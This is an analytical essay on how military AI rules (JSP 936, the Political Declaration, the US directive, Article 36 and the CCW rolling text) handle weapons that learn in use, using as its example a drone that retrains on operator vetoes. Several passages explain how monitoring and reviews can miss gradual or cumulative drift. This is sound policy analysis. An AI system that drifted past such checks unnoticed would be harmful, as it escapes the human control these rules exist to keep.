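Suppose a British unit flies a drone that adjusts its target recognition based on its operators' approvals and refusals. Before the drone enters service, the project team must define its operating conditions and performance targets, and limit its behaviour, perhaps to a certain area, period or set of functions. Once it is in service, staff must monitor its surroundings and performance. When the AI is updated, testers must check both existing and new behaviours to catch problems such as "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a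 new one. JSP 936 gives regression testing as one way to do this. Users must take part in testing after retraining. If the drone behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must stop using it until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it.

Another clause nearly covers the problem of learning from vetoes. When people and AI train together and learn from each other's behaviour, it requires assurance of each team's overall behaviour, case by case. Two identical drones that trained with different operators might therefore need separate checks. This would be expensive, but a cautious operator and an aggressive one could teach the same software different habits.

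JSP 936 also allows that testers may not be able to keep up. It lists adaptive behaviour among the features that can make assurance uncertain. If this uncertainty makes a particular application too risky, the ministry must not adopt AI for it. Britain could reject a learning weapon on this ground even if it had passed every test so far.

The clause that mentions online learning is weaker. Plans for a system that will change in place "should" include how the team will control the learning and maintain confidence in the result. However, another clause requires processes to keep behaviour acceptable in any AI intended for modification, so the weaker wording may make little difference.

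A bigger concern is that teams may not yet be able to follow all of JSP 936. The cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in 2024. Teams that can't meet a requirement may tailor it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. A handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre has since provided some practical help. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, it treats AI risks as changing over time and needing continuous management. Even so, there are still practical challenges in applying JSP 936, which are the subject of *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026).

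### The Political Declaration and self-learning systems

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* extended similar commitments beyond NATO. The United States launched it at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

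One of the declaration's ten measures explicitly calls for governments to check, for instance by monitoring, that no "critical safety features" have got worse in "self-learning or continuously updating" systems. Another, much like NATO's governability principle, covers detecting unintended consequences and deactivating systems that misbehave. The declaration also says states should train people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily.

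Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, interpret the learning clause as calling for additional safeguards in proportion to the harm a failure could do. Payroll software and a missile could then both learn in use, but the missile would need much stronger checks. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the declaration.

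The learning clause covers only "critical safety features", however, and it is debatable whether target recognition is one. A drone's off switch, time limit and area limit could all still work while its model learned to mistake lorries for tanks. The sentence before the clause partly makes up for this by calling for rigorous testing of the safety, security and effectiveness of all military AI across its life cycle.

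The declaration was never legally binding. Endorsing states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the diplomatic process ended after the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In October 2025, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. About a third of the countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 agreed to a new declaration on military AI. The United States and China opted out, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

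The 2023 text has no expiry date, so governments can still follow it. But the endorsing states also promised to release information about how they were implementing it and to keep discussing it with each other. Without regular meetings, they face less pressure to keep these promises.

### Recognising that something has gone wrong

Being able to deactivate a weapon helps only if someone recognises that its behaviour is unintended, which can be difficult when the weapon learns. If a drone gradually gets worse at telling lorries from tanks, each target it proposes may still look plausible on the operator's screen, and the operator may have no reason to deactivate it.

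Defenders can reply that the rules don't rely on the operator alone. NATO pairs deactivation with the ability to detect unintended consequences. JSP 936 requires monitoring and recommends that an expert also check the output of AI that supports important or risky decisions. Monitoring can also be automatic. Steene and Jenks cite space rockets with systems that detect a failure and trigger self-destruction faster than a person could. A monitor could similarly ground a drone that left its permitted area. Engineers could also test the drone's updated model on a fixed library of labelled images after every sortie, so they would find out before the next flight if it now classified an ambulance as a tank.

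This is a good answer for faults that the library contains. Faults that appear only in new surroundings are harder to detect, because somebody has to compare the drone's proposals on real sorties with what was actually there. Suppose learning has raised the share of wrong proposals from 2% to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, reviewers would need to check about 390 proposals, which would take 39 sorties at ten proposals per sortie. A drone that adjusted itself after every sortie would have changed dozens of times by then, so the reviewers would have measured a mixture of different models.

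A release update avoids this last problem because the model stays fixed while the evidence builds up. For learning in use, the defence depends on a strict reading of the British rules. JSP 936 requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate", and a weapon that changes faster than anyone can measure its performance arguably can't meet that requirement. A strict official could refuse to field it on those grounds, but the text would also allow a more lenient one to decide that the image library was enough.

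### Thresholds, test designs and veto data

The texts don't specify how much worse a system may become before someone must switch it off. NATO gives no figure, the declaration refers only to degraded safety features, and JSP 936 uses phrases such as "acceptable level". This is understandable, since a single error limit would not suit both payroll software and missiles, and JSP 936 makes each project define its own performance targets. But unless a project publishes those targets, outsiders can't tell whether they are strict.

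Individual programmes also decide the details of testing. Britain requires tests of old and new behaviour after an update, but JSP 936 doesn't specify how many old cases testers must repeat or require them to finish before the next mission. NATO's certification standard could have helped by establishing a common procedure, but as a process standard it probably wouldn't have set a pass mark.

None of the texts has a specific rule for data from operators' vetoes. Britain's general data rules would still apply to a log of vetoes used for training. The team would have to record where the data came from and control changes to it as carefully as changes to the software. It should also check that the labels are accurate. Yet even a complete and secure log can be misleading training data if it leaves out the operators' reasons. JSP 936, NATO's principles and the declaration do not require operators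 to record those reasons, nor do they address whether developers may train a system to treat a veto as a lost reward.

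## The case that the rules presuppose a weapon that stays as tested

Training on vetoes is one of several ways a weapon can move away from the version its testers saw. Critics can argue that the existing rules cope badly with any such movement, because approval, training and legal review all describe the weapon as it was at its last test. The argument has four steps:

1. To judge whether to use a weapon, a commander has to predict what it will do.
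2. That prediction rests on tests of a particular configuration, meaning one combination of hardware, software, parameters and stored memory.
3. A system that learns in use leaves that configuration.
4. Its approval, and the training of the people who use it, may therefore no longer describe the weapon they have.

Each step has support in published work on weapons law and testing, but the chain as a whole is an inference from several authors.

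### Why judgment depends on tests

International law already requires commanders to predict the effects of an attack. The rule of proportionality, as Buchan (2026) sets it out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon can't estimate either without some idea of how the weapon will behave.

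Limits on where a weapon may go can reduce the need for prediction. A commander who confines a drone to a patch of sea that holds only enemy warships doesn't need to know how well it tells a frigate from a ferry. But the commander still has to predict that the drone will stay inside the patch and that no ferry will enter it.

Predicting how a weapon will behave from its tests depends on the weapon staying as tested, which used to be too obvious to mention. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* describes the traditional assumption about rifles, shells and missiles: "The system in service was the system you had assessed." The note advertises legal advice to weapons developers, so its publisher has a commercial interest in the assumption failing, but the description is fair.

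Operators can predict what a weapon will do from experience as well as from tests, and engineers can read conventional code to see why it does what it does. A neural network is much harder to read. Buchan warns that a good record of telling combatants from civilians, without a technical explanation for it, may be "more luck than judgement". The difficulty of reading a neural network makes tests more important, but also makes it harder to know whether their results still apply after the system has changed.

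Operator training can also go out of date when a system keeps learning. Under the US Department of Defense directive, the services must certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, and must review that training "periodically". An operator who learned in spring that a drone struggles with river crossings may be watching for the wrong fault by autumn.

### Learning within bounds

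By definition, a system that learns in use no longer has the configuration that was tested, but the change may not affect its behaviour in a way that matters. Defenders of learning weapons can reply that testers should examine the learning process and the limits on it, because a process can be predictable within bounds even when nobody knows its exact state.

Assaad and McFarland (2023), in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, give the example of a weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target. Nobody can say beforehand exactly how far ahead it will aim at each speed and distance, but its task is still to locate and shoot targets. They call this optimisation, and they think it needs no new legal review as long as it doesn't raise the risk of unlawful behaviour. For instance, the weapon must not learn to fire at targets closer to civilians than the original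 review considered, even if that would destroy more targets.

A simple design shows how such a bound could work. Suppose the approved model gives each vehicle a score s, and learning may add a correction c of at most 0.05 in either direction. The drone proposes a vehicle when s + c is above 0.8. Whatever it learns from vetoes and approvals, it can never propose a vehicle that the approved model scored at 0.75 or below. Testers can therefore find the worst case for their image library before the drone flies, by counting the civilian vehicles in it that the approved model scores above 0.75.

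The bound also limits how much the drone can gain from learning. If the approved model scores a tank covered in tyres at 0.3, a correction of 0.05 won't raise the score enough for the drone to propose the tank. With a limit of 0.6, the drone could learn to propose it, but could also learn to propose every lorry that originally scored above 0.2.

If a weapon has more freedom to learn, reviewers would have to foresee what it might encounter, how it would change in response and whether the result would be lawful. Assaad and McFarland think this may be infeasible "for all but the most tightly constrained learning systems". The fixed-configuration argument is therefore much stronger against open-ended learning than against tightly bounded learning. In a 2018 document they quote, the Pentagon favours bounded learning, with software that holds a system to "allowable, predictable, and recoverable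 behaviors" as it runs.

### When ten small updates add up

Several small updates can add up to a large change in a weapon without any of them triggering a new review. Suppose reviewers approve a drone when 5% of the vehicles it proposes as targets are civilian, and a new review is necessary only if a single update raises this error rate by more than one percentage point. Ten updates that each add 0.4 points would raise the rate to 9% without a new review.

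| Version | Error rate | Rise since previous version | Rise since approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 5.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Update 2 | 5.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Update 3 | 6.2% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Update 10 | 9.0% | 0.4 | 4.0 |

If officials compare each version with the one before, they never order a new review, even though the number of civilian vehicles in every thousand proposals has risen from 50 to 90. If they compare each version with the approved one, they order one after the third update.

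Real updates would not all go in the same direction. If each were equally likely to add or remove 0.4 points, the changes would often cancel out, but the drone would still end up more than one point worse about 17% of the time. Updates are most likely to keep going in one direction when they are all trained on the same mistake, such as a unit's habit of approving doubtful lorries.

Comparing with the approved version also makes the change easier to measure. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.0% to 5.4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, reviewers would need to check nearly 19,000 proposals. They would need only about 225 to detect the full rise from 5% to 9%. A team that tests each of the ten small steps separately may honestly report no significant difference every time.

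The US directive uses the better baseline. Its "substantially differ" threshold for a new senior review compares a modified weapon with the "previously approved weapon system", so on a natural reading all ten updates count together. The operational test office sets standards for collecting data after fielding, but the directive doesn't make any office responsible for tracking the cumulative change. In practice, the programme office that makes the updates would probably have to notice that they had together crossed that threshold.

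Senior review also has little public precedent to follow. Human Rights Watch cited a Pentagon spokesperson in its analysis of the 2023 directive who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review. When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

### What Article 36 requires

Lawyers provide a separate check under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". SIPRI (2017), a peace research institute in Stockholm, says the aim is to establish whether a weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in armed conflict.

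More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The United States is not a party, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. It says Article 36 does not reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can seldom tell how thorough they are.

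According to a 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reviewers consider a weapon's "normal or expected use" and need not foresee every possible misuse. A developer would find it hard to argue that learning a bad lesson from operators is misuse if the weapon was designed to learn from them, because such learning is part of its normal use. If this inference from the guide's wording is right, the lawyers reviewing the weapon would have to examine what it could become.

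Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed ground vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well when driving fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist based on those results. Buchan doesn't say so, but learning could make the checklist out of date. If the vehicle became worse at dusk as it learned, a commander could follow every condition and still use the vehicle where it was unreliable.

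Article 36 covers more software than the US directive. Buchan argues that Lavender, an Israeli system that flags suspected militants for human analysts to check, is a "means" of warfare and needs review even though people make the final targeting decision. By the same reasoning, a state party would have to review a learning program that only ranks targets. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so such a program could go unreviewed there.

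### When a modification makes a weapon new

Whether a changed weapon needs another legal review depends on what counts as "new", which Article 36 doesn't define. The ICRC guide covers an existing weapon whose function has changed, and also a weapon that passed its review but is "subsequently modified", with no minimum size for the modification. Britain's Ministry of Defence was similarly strict in a 2016 document that Buchan quotes, promising further review after "any change in a systems' use or capability".

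Buchan prefers a higher threshold, a material change. Changing defensive software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would meet this threshold, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Jevglevskaja, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, applies the duty to existing systems when an adaptation alters their use or effects. US Army policy is similar. As the Lieber Institute article explains, if soldiers substantially change a fielded system's intended use or anticipated effects, its legal opinion is no longer valid and Army lawyers must review the system again.

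The strictest reading of the British and ICRC wording would require legal review of all ten updates. A material-change test might require none if reviewers looked at each update separately. The Army rule fits the problem better because the test is whether the original legal opinion still describes the weapon, though someone has to notice when it doesn't. Pump Court Chambers considers the exact threshold unsettled but argues that an update can make a weapon legally new if it changes how the weapon selects or engages targets.

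Another difficulty is that a learning weapon modifies itself. Assaad and McFarland see no problem in extending "modification" to changes a system makes automatically, but the Army policy, as the Lieber Institute describes it, refers to modifications by soldiers. If a drone trains on refusals, a soldier who vetoes a target may unknowingly help modify the drone. The policy's drafters probably did not have this kind of modification in mind.

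### Legal review for weapons that keep learning

Some states and scholars want legal reviews to continue for as long as a weapon is in service. Australia's 2024 guide extends legal review of autonomous weapons from inception through to in-service use, and Buchan cites Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders (2023) as supporting continuous review. Buchan disagrees and argues that only a material change makes a weapon new. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because a state that reviews only material changes still needs to know when one has happened. Buchan's approach would therefore require continuous monitoring of a learning weapon, even if it doesn't require continuous legal review.

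Vestner and Rossi (2021), whom Assaad and McFarland quote at length, describe how continuous checking might work. Officials would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios and acknowledge that they had not foreseen everything. Developers would then monitor it in operation and report to regulators, who could reassess it and order corrections.

A review after the weapon has learned may come too late. Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, but by the time lawyers examine a new behaviour, the weapon may already have attacked someone because of it. Assaad and McFarland therefore propose that each review cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything it might reasonably learn before the next review, all of which must be lawful. For example, if engineers could guarantee that no update would add more than 0.4 points to the error rate, and lawyers had accepted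 a rise of one point, the next review would have to take place before the third update. Setting that deadline requires a limit on how fast the weapon can change.

Boothby (2018), another scholar they quote, thinks a system could acceptably learn to detect civilians more reliably, but not to loosen constraints that reflect the law on targeting. This suggests letting vetoes make the drone only more cautious. In the earlier formula, the correction c could be negative but never positive. The drone would miss more military vehicles, but it could never propose a vehicle that the approved model would have left alone. The limit on c wouldn't control when the drone sent its proposals or how much detail it showed the operator.

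Repeating legal reviews as weapons learn would be very difficult in practice. Reviewers would need access to weapons in combat zones, and 500 drones that learn separately could become 500 different weapons. SIPRI's *Article 36 Reviews* (2017) describes a system that could help by reporting its own learning and modifications, so that its user can tell whether a new legal review might be necessary. This would save time, but the reporting software would also need testing, because lawyers would rely on it to decide when to review a weapon again.

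Cost is another obstacle. Boulanin, who directs SIPRI's work on AI governance, noted in 2015 that reviews of autonomous weapons require complex tests of performance and the risk of losing control. He saw the expense as a strong reason for states to share information and good practice. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has supported an informal UN process for such exchanges. A shared method would help countries that buy learning weapons but have few specialists. These countries would still have to conduct their own reviews because, under the ICRC guide, a buyer cannot rely on the seller's assessment or another state's.

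### What a veto does to the weapon

The rules may also presuppose that a veto stops an attack without changing how the weapon behaves later. The US directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition treats a veto like an emergency stop, whose only purpose is to end the attack in time.

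If a weapon trains on refusals, each veto also helps determine what operators will see later. This could be useful, just as a trainee should learn from an instructor's corrections. But it gives the operator two jobs, judging the current strike and training the weapon, and these can conflict. An operator who wants to spare a real tank because it is next to a clinic might hesitate if they think the refusal will teach the drone to ignore tanks. An operator who doesn't know about the training can't take it into account.

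Before a weapon enters service, the US senior review checks that operators can exercise appropriate judgment. If the weapon learns from vetoes, this check shows how operators work with the version that has not yet learned from them. A fairly direct inference is that this evidence becomes less relevant as vetoes accumulate.

### Assumption or silence

A rule assumes something if it can't do its job unless that thing is true, and is silent about something if it still applies but gives no instructions on it. The difference matters because officials can fill a gap under the existing text, whereas a false assumption may require a new rule.

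The texts acknowledge that weapons can change. The US directive requires tests after changes, the ICRC guide covers modified weapons, and both Britain's rulebook and the Political Declaration mention systems that learn. Human Rights Watch notes that the 2012 US directive sought to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence", and criticises the new phrase as weaker. The new phrase also allows for a weapon whose exact state is unknown, if testers have good evidence about its limits.

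The texts support a narrower assumption, that a weapon stays the same between one check and the next. The directive refers to "modified versions" and to each "new or revised operating state", and testers can apply those terms only if they can tell one version from another. The stages listed in Article 36 end with adoption, so lawyers who want later reviews have to treat the changed weapon as new. Updates issued as releases fit the assumption, but learning in use does not unless engineers freeze the weapon between checks or limit how much it can change.

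The US directive does not address the effects of a veto, including whether it leaves the software unchanged. An operator can stop an attack in the moment either way. Some of the directive's general rules could help. After initial operational testing, the operational test office can direct the collection of system data, which could include refusals, and weapons must use data sources that relevant staff can audit. An auditor could therefore ask to see the log of refusals, but the directive does not require anyone to check whether training on that log has changed which proposals operators see or how long they have to refuse them.

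## The case for limiting learning by treaty: the UN talks

A treaty could settle much of this by requiring a person to approve any change a weapon makes to how it chooses targets before the change takes effect. States have discussed versions of that idea at the UN for most of a decade. In December 2025, a UN draft on autonomous weapons mentioned machine learning in a clause about weapons that alter their own missions. The draft is not legally binding, and in November 2026 states postponed deciding whether its successor should be.

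### The expert group and its consensus rule

The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks on autonomous weapons to 2013, when the treaty's members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. All 128 member states can take part, and the group decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's meetings, records that its task from 2024 to 2026 was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". States could therefore agree on wording without first agreeing whether it would become law. The chair, the Dutch ambassador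 Robert in den Bosch, revised a rolling text of these elements from session to session.

### Early proposals on weapons that learn

The eleven guiding principles that CCW states adopted in 2019 affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that people stay responsible for decisions to use them, and that developers should assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment. These principles would apply to a drone that trains on its operators' vetoes, much as NATO's would, but they do not mention learning or limit what the drone may learn.

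China had already been more specific in a working paper of April 2018, which listed five characteristics of the weapons it would ban. Such a weapon carries enough payload to kill, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, and kills regardless of conditions and targets. The fifth characteristic is "evolution", which means that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

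French officials instead wanted to rule out weapons that could change their own rules of operation, particularly on engaging targets, beyond a framework that people had set. Under this approach, a drone whose commander had told it to attack tanks could learn to recognise them under snow, but could not decide to attack supply lorries as well. France and Germany, with several other European states, later promoted what diplomats call the two-tier approach, under which states would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest.

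In May 2021, the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and a ban on those that target people. The first ban would not rule out all learning. It might allow a drone whose learning can shift a score by only 0.05, and it might cover a neural network that nobody can explain, even if the network is frozen. It does seem to rule out open-ended learning in target recognition, since nobody could predict the effects of a model that doesn't exist yet.

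In 2023 the United States and six partners, including Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed draft articles based on existing humanitarian law. The articles would confirm that states may not use inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons, and would leave most other risks to national measures such as testing, training and limits on operations. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that the draft articles were before the group again in 2025. Their backers would let a user launch a learning weapon, like any other weapon, if the user can limit its effects as the law requires.

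### Does China's definition cover any real weapon?

If a weapon must have all five of China's characteristics to meet the definition, almost nothing that armed forces build qualifies. The Harpy attacks only radars that match its onboard library, so it is not indiscriminate in China's sense, and it doesn't learn. Russia's V2U drone comes closer to meeting the definition, because its operator apparently cannot stop it, but there is no evidence that it learns either.

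Even a weapon that learns could easily fall outside the ban. A drone that retrains itself after every sortie and begins to attack farm lorries would not be banned if it had a working off switch, because it would lack the third characteristic, that it cannot be stopped. To break the ban, a state would have to build a weapon that it could not stop, that attacked indiscriminately and that developed beyond what its makers expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so states would give up very little by promising not to build one. Existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, whether or not they learn.

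China's paper presents its list of characteristics as open to additions, which leaves some room to read any one of them, such as evolution, as grounds for a ban. But then a lethal payload alone would also be grounds for a ban, and every missile would qualify. A 2022 Chinese paper points to the stricter reading, that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned. It attached the same five to "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and described others as acceptable if people could control and suspend them at any time.

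China's definition is therefore too narrow to limit learning in practice, although China deserves credit for identifying self-directed learning early as a separate danger. China has since joined the consensus on a much broader description, under which a weapon can count as autonomous even if it doesn't learn and can be switched off.

### The clause on machine learning

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. The US directive has a similar phrase that mentions judgment but not control. Neither document requires a person to approve each attack.

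The December text lists several measures that judgment and control should involve. People responsible for the weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. States should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This is the only clause in the text that mentions machine learning.

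The text doesn't define "mission parameters", which are different from a neural network's parameters. They probably include the limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks. Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack tanks in one valley for two hours. If the drone learns to search the next valley too, or adds supply lorries to its target list, it has modified its mission and the clause applies.

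The lorry under a tarpaulin, whose score rose from 0.3 to 0.9 after retraining, is a harder case. The drone's orders still specify tanks, but its model now misclassifies some lorries as tanks. A developer could argue that no mission parameter has changed. An opponent could answer that the commander's choice of target type means little if the software can change which vehicles count as tanks. The opponent's reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but the developer's is closer to its wording.

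"Human intervention" is awkward too, particularly for vetoes. If the drone lowers a score because its operator refused a target, the developer could claim that the clause is satisfied because a person's intervention led to the change. But the operator intervened in an attack and may not have known that the refusal would alter the software. Closing this loophole would require the clause to say that a person must approve the modification itself.

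The word "significantly" also raises the problem of small changes that add up. In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, an account of a January meeting with observers to the treaty, Acheson (2026) recorded worries about that word and about systems that update continuously. "Real-time" could cause a similar dispute if a drone retrains itself overnight between sorties, but the clause says "including", so slower kinds of learning should fall under it as well.

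Other measures in the December text would limit the damage from bad learning whatever its cause. Suppose a drone may carry out at most ten attacks without approval, and learning raises the share of its attacks that hit civilian vehicles from 5% to 9%. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one rises from about 40% to 61%. These are serious increases, but the drone can't make more than ten wrongful attacks however badly it learns. Unlike rules that depend on detecting the change, a limit on the number of attacks works even when nobody has noticed it.

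Under the deactivation clause, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone with a self-destruct timer and no radio link could therefore meet the requirement, even though nobody could veto its attacks.

The clauses on testing and review might cover the lorry problem where the mission clause doesn't. States should review any modification that significantly affects how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. This arguably includes changes that a weapon makes to itself, because the wording isn't limited to modifications made by engineers. States should also test and evaluate the weapon, including with realistic simulations. The listed measures apply "as applicable" throughout the weapon's life, but the text sets no schedule for repeating the tests. It has no rule on training with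 operators' refusals, although it includes measures to reduce automation bias and provide understandable interfaces.

### What changed before the September 2026 agreement

The chair circulated a new version on 5 June 2026 and put it into a draft report in July. After another revision on 3 September, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The main changes relevant to learning weapons, or to the strength of the text in general, were these:

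| Subject | December 2025 text | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the mission | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention | A clause on mission parameters was still there on 4 September |
| Predictability | People must be able to anticipate effects, but there is no separate rule on predictability | The July draft added one, and the chair clarified its terms in September |
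| Targets | "Military objects" only, within a defined perimeter | The restriction on the kind of target had gone by July |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States shall refrain | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
| Scope of humanitarian law | Applies "regardless of the technology used" | The chair removed the reference to technology on 3 September |

Predictability was the most important addition to the text for weapons that learn. Observers had complained in January that it was missing. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed a paragraph in the July draft requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A drone that retrains itself freely could hardly meet the predictability requirement. The ICRC also valued an older prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate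 and limit as the law requires. Together, these rules come close to the ICRC's 2021 position, though they do not mention learning.

Some delegations objected that terms in the later rules on understanding a weapon were not agreed terms in humanitarian law. In den Bosch kept the paragraph but added explanations, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September. He also changed a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon into one to ensure that it can be understood. The following week, he described the final text as requiring that an autonomous weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". His summary didn't mention predictability, which differs substantially from understanding when a weapon learns, because an engineer may understand how a drone learns and still be unable to predict what it will learn.

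The ICRC regretted the loss of the rule on targets. It wanted states to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but they may get off before the weapon strikes. The restriction would also have helped with learning, because a drone limited to tanks and radars has fewer chances to learn a misleading pattern than one that may attack anything serving a military purpose.

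In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacturing and transfers because states could not agree on a verb. Some rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the package. Belgium had warned in March against deleting paragraphs to reach consensus, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

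The chair also said the text now used "material" throughout, because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. If the clause on mission parameters followed this pattern, the test would be whether a drone had materially changed its mission. That test would be closer to Buchan's threshold for a new legal review, but officials would still have to decide which changes are material.

The clause was still in the draft at the last formal meeting before adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record there its understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. The statement shows how a state could read the clause narrowly, though not whether the final wording still names machine learning. On such a reading, a drone that retrains its recognition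 model while searching an approved valley for an approved type of target arguably stays within its authorised mission.

Türkiye added that words such as "must" in the text only reflect each state's existing obligations, and that references to control and judgment create no new legal standard. No other state had to agree with this interpretation. But if states are free to read the text this way, the mission clause gives a government little reason to change a programme its lawyers have already approved.

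### Which weapons the text would cover

In den Bosch told the same meeting that the description of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. This test suits weapons that learn, because if a surveillance drone with a small warhead somehow became able to find and attack targets by itself, its makers could not cite its original purpose to deny that it was an autonomous weapon. The test could also cover the Altius, which is semi-autonomous only because of how people use it.

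The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen and a class of targets from which the system chooses. The US definitions make nearly the same distinction. A weapon that chooses targets within a class meets the UN description, but the chair's explanation does not settle Tan's case, in which a tank formation scatters before the swarm arrives.

The description excludes weapons that can't attack without an operator's approval, which leaves much the same gap as the US exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. A treaty based on this text could therefore limit learning in a drone that rarely receives input from its operator, but not in a targeting system whose operator constantly rejects its proposals.

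### Why states might ban learning in use

The first argument for a ban is that commanders must predict an attack's effects, which is hard to do with a weapon that has changed since its last test. A ban on learning during use would address this problem directly, whereas a general rule on predictability would leave officials to argue about how much prediction is enough.

States could also adopt a ban now without having to scrap any weapons, because no fielded weapon is publicly known to learn in use. Engineers could still issue release updates. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent, because states banned those weapons before any army had used them widely. In den Bosch made the argument about timing to Reuters (2026) in March, warning that "We will be overtaken by technological developments" if states wait.

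A country that limits learning in its own weapons gets no protection from rivals that don't. If two armies each suspect that the other's drones adapt between sorties, each has a reason to let its own adapt too, even if both would prefer weapons that keep behaving as they did in testing. A treaty could let them avoid this if each could check that the other was complying. Checking is a serious technical problem, because a drone that learns and one that doesn't may have identical hardware and differ only in their software.

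Under a ban, operators would not have to consider what a refusal might teach the drone during its mission. Enemies could no longer mislead a drone during a mission, though they could still try to corrupt the data engineers use for the next release.

### Why states might reject a ban

Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate told the September meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that his government saw no convincing arguments for preventive restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The argument that existing law is enough has force. If a commander launches a drone near a village knowing that it has started to mistake lorries for tanks, the attack is already unlawful, and a treaty on learning would add nothing.

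This argument is weaker when the commander doesn't know the system has changed. Humanitarian law generally judges people by the information reasonably available to them. If a drone changed overnight and nobody told the commander, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for what follows. Reuters reported that states in favour of new rules want to close gaps in accountability. A duty not to field drones that can change this way would apply earlier, to the government that chose the design.

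Definitions are a harder problem for supporters of a ban. A treaty that prohibited changes to a model's parameters during operations would not cover a system with a fixed language model that keeps notes from one mission to the next. Prohibiting all changes to stored memory would also ban a drone that records a new obstacle on its map. China wrote its 2018 definition before large language models became common, and it describes a device that learns through contact with its environment. A definition written in 2028 could become outdated just as quickly. CCW states can amend a protocol, but the consensus rule makes this slow.

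Drafters could reduce the problem by defining the prohibited result without specifying the method. For example, a rule might forbid any unapproved change that alters which objects a weapon will attack. It would apply to parameters and stored notes but not to the map. Officials would still need a way to detect such changes, but the wording wouldn't depend on one kind of software.

The humanitarian objection deserves the most attention, because a ban meant to protect civilians could harm them. Suppose a fleet of drones flies 20 sorties a day and wrongly attacks an ambulance on 1% of them. Over the 30 days that a slow release takes, the fleet would fly 600 sorties and make six such attacks. If the drones could learn from the first mistake overnight, most of the other five might not happen. Russia's delegate made the broader argument that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce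 harm.

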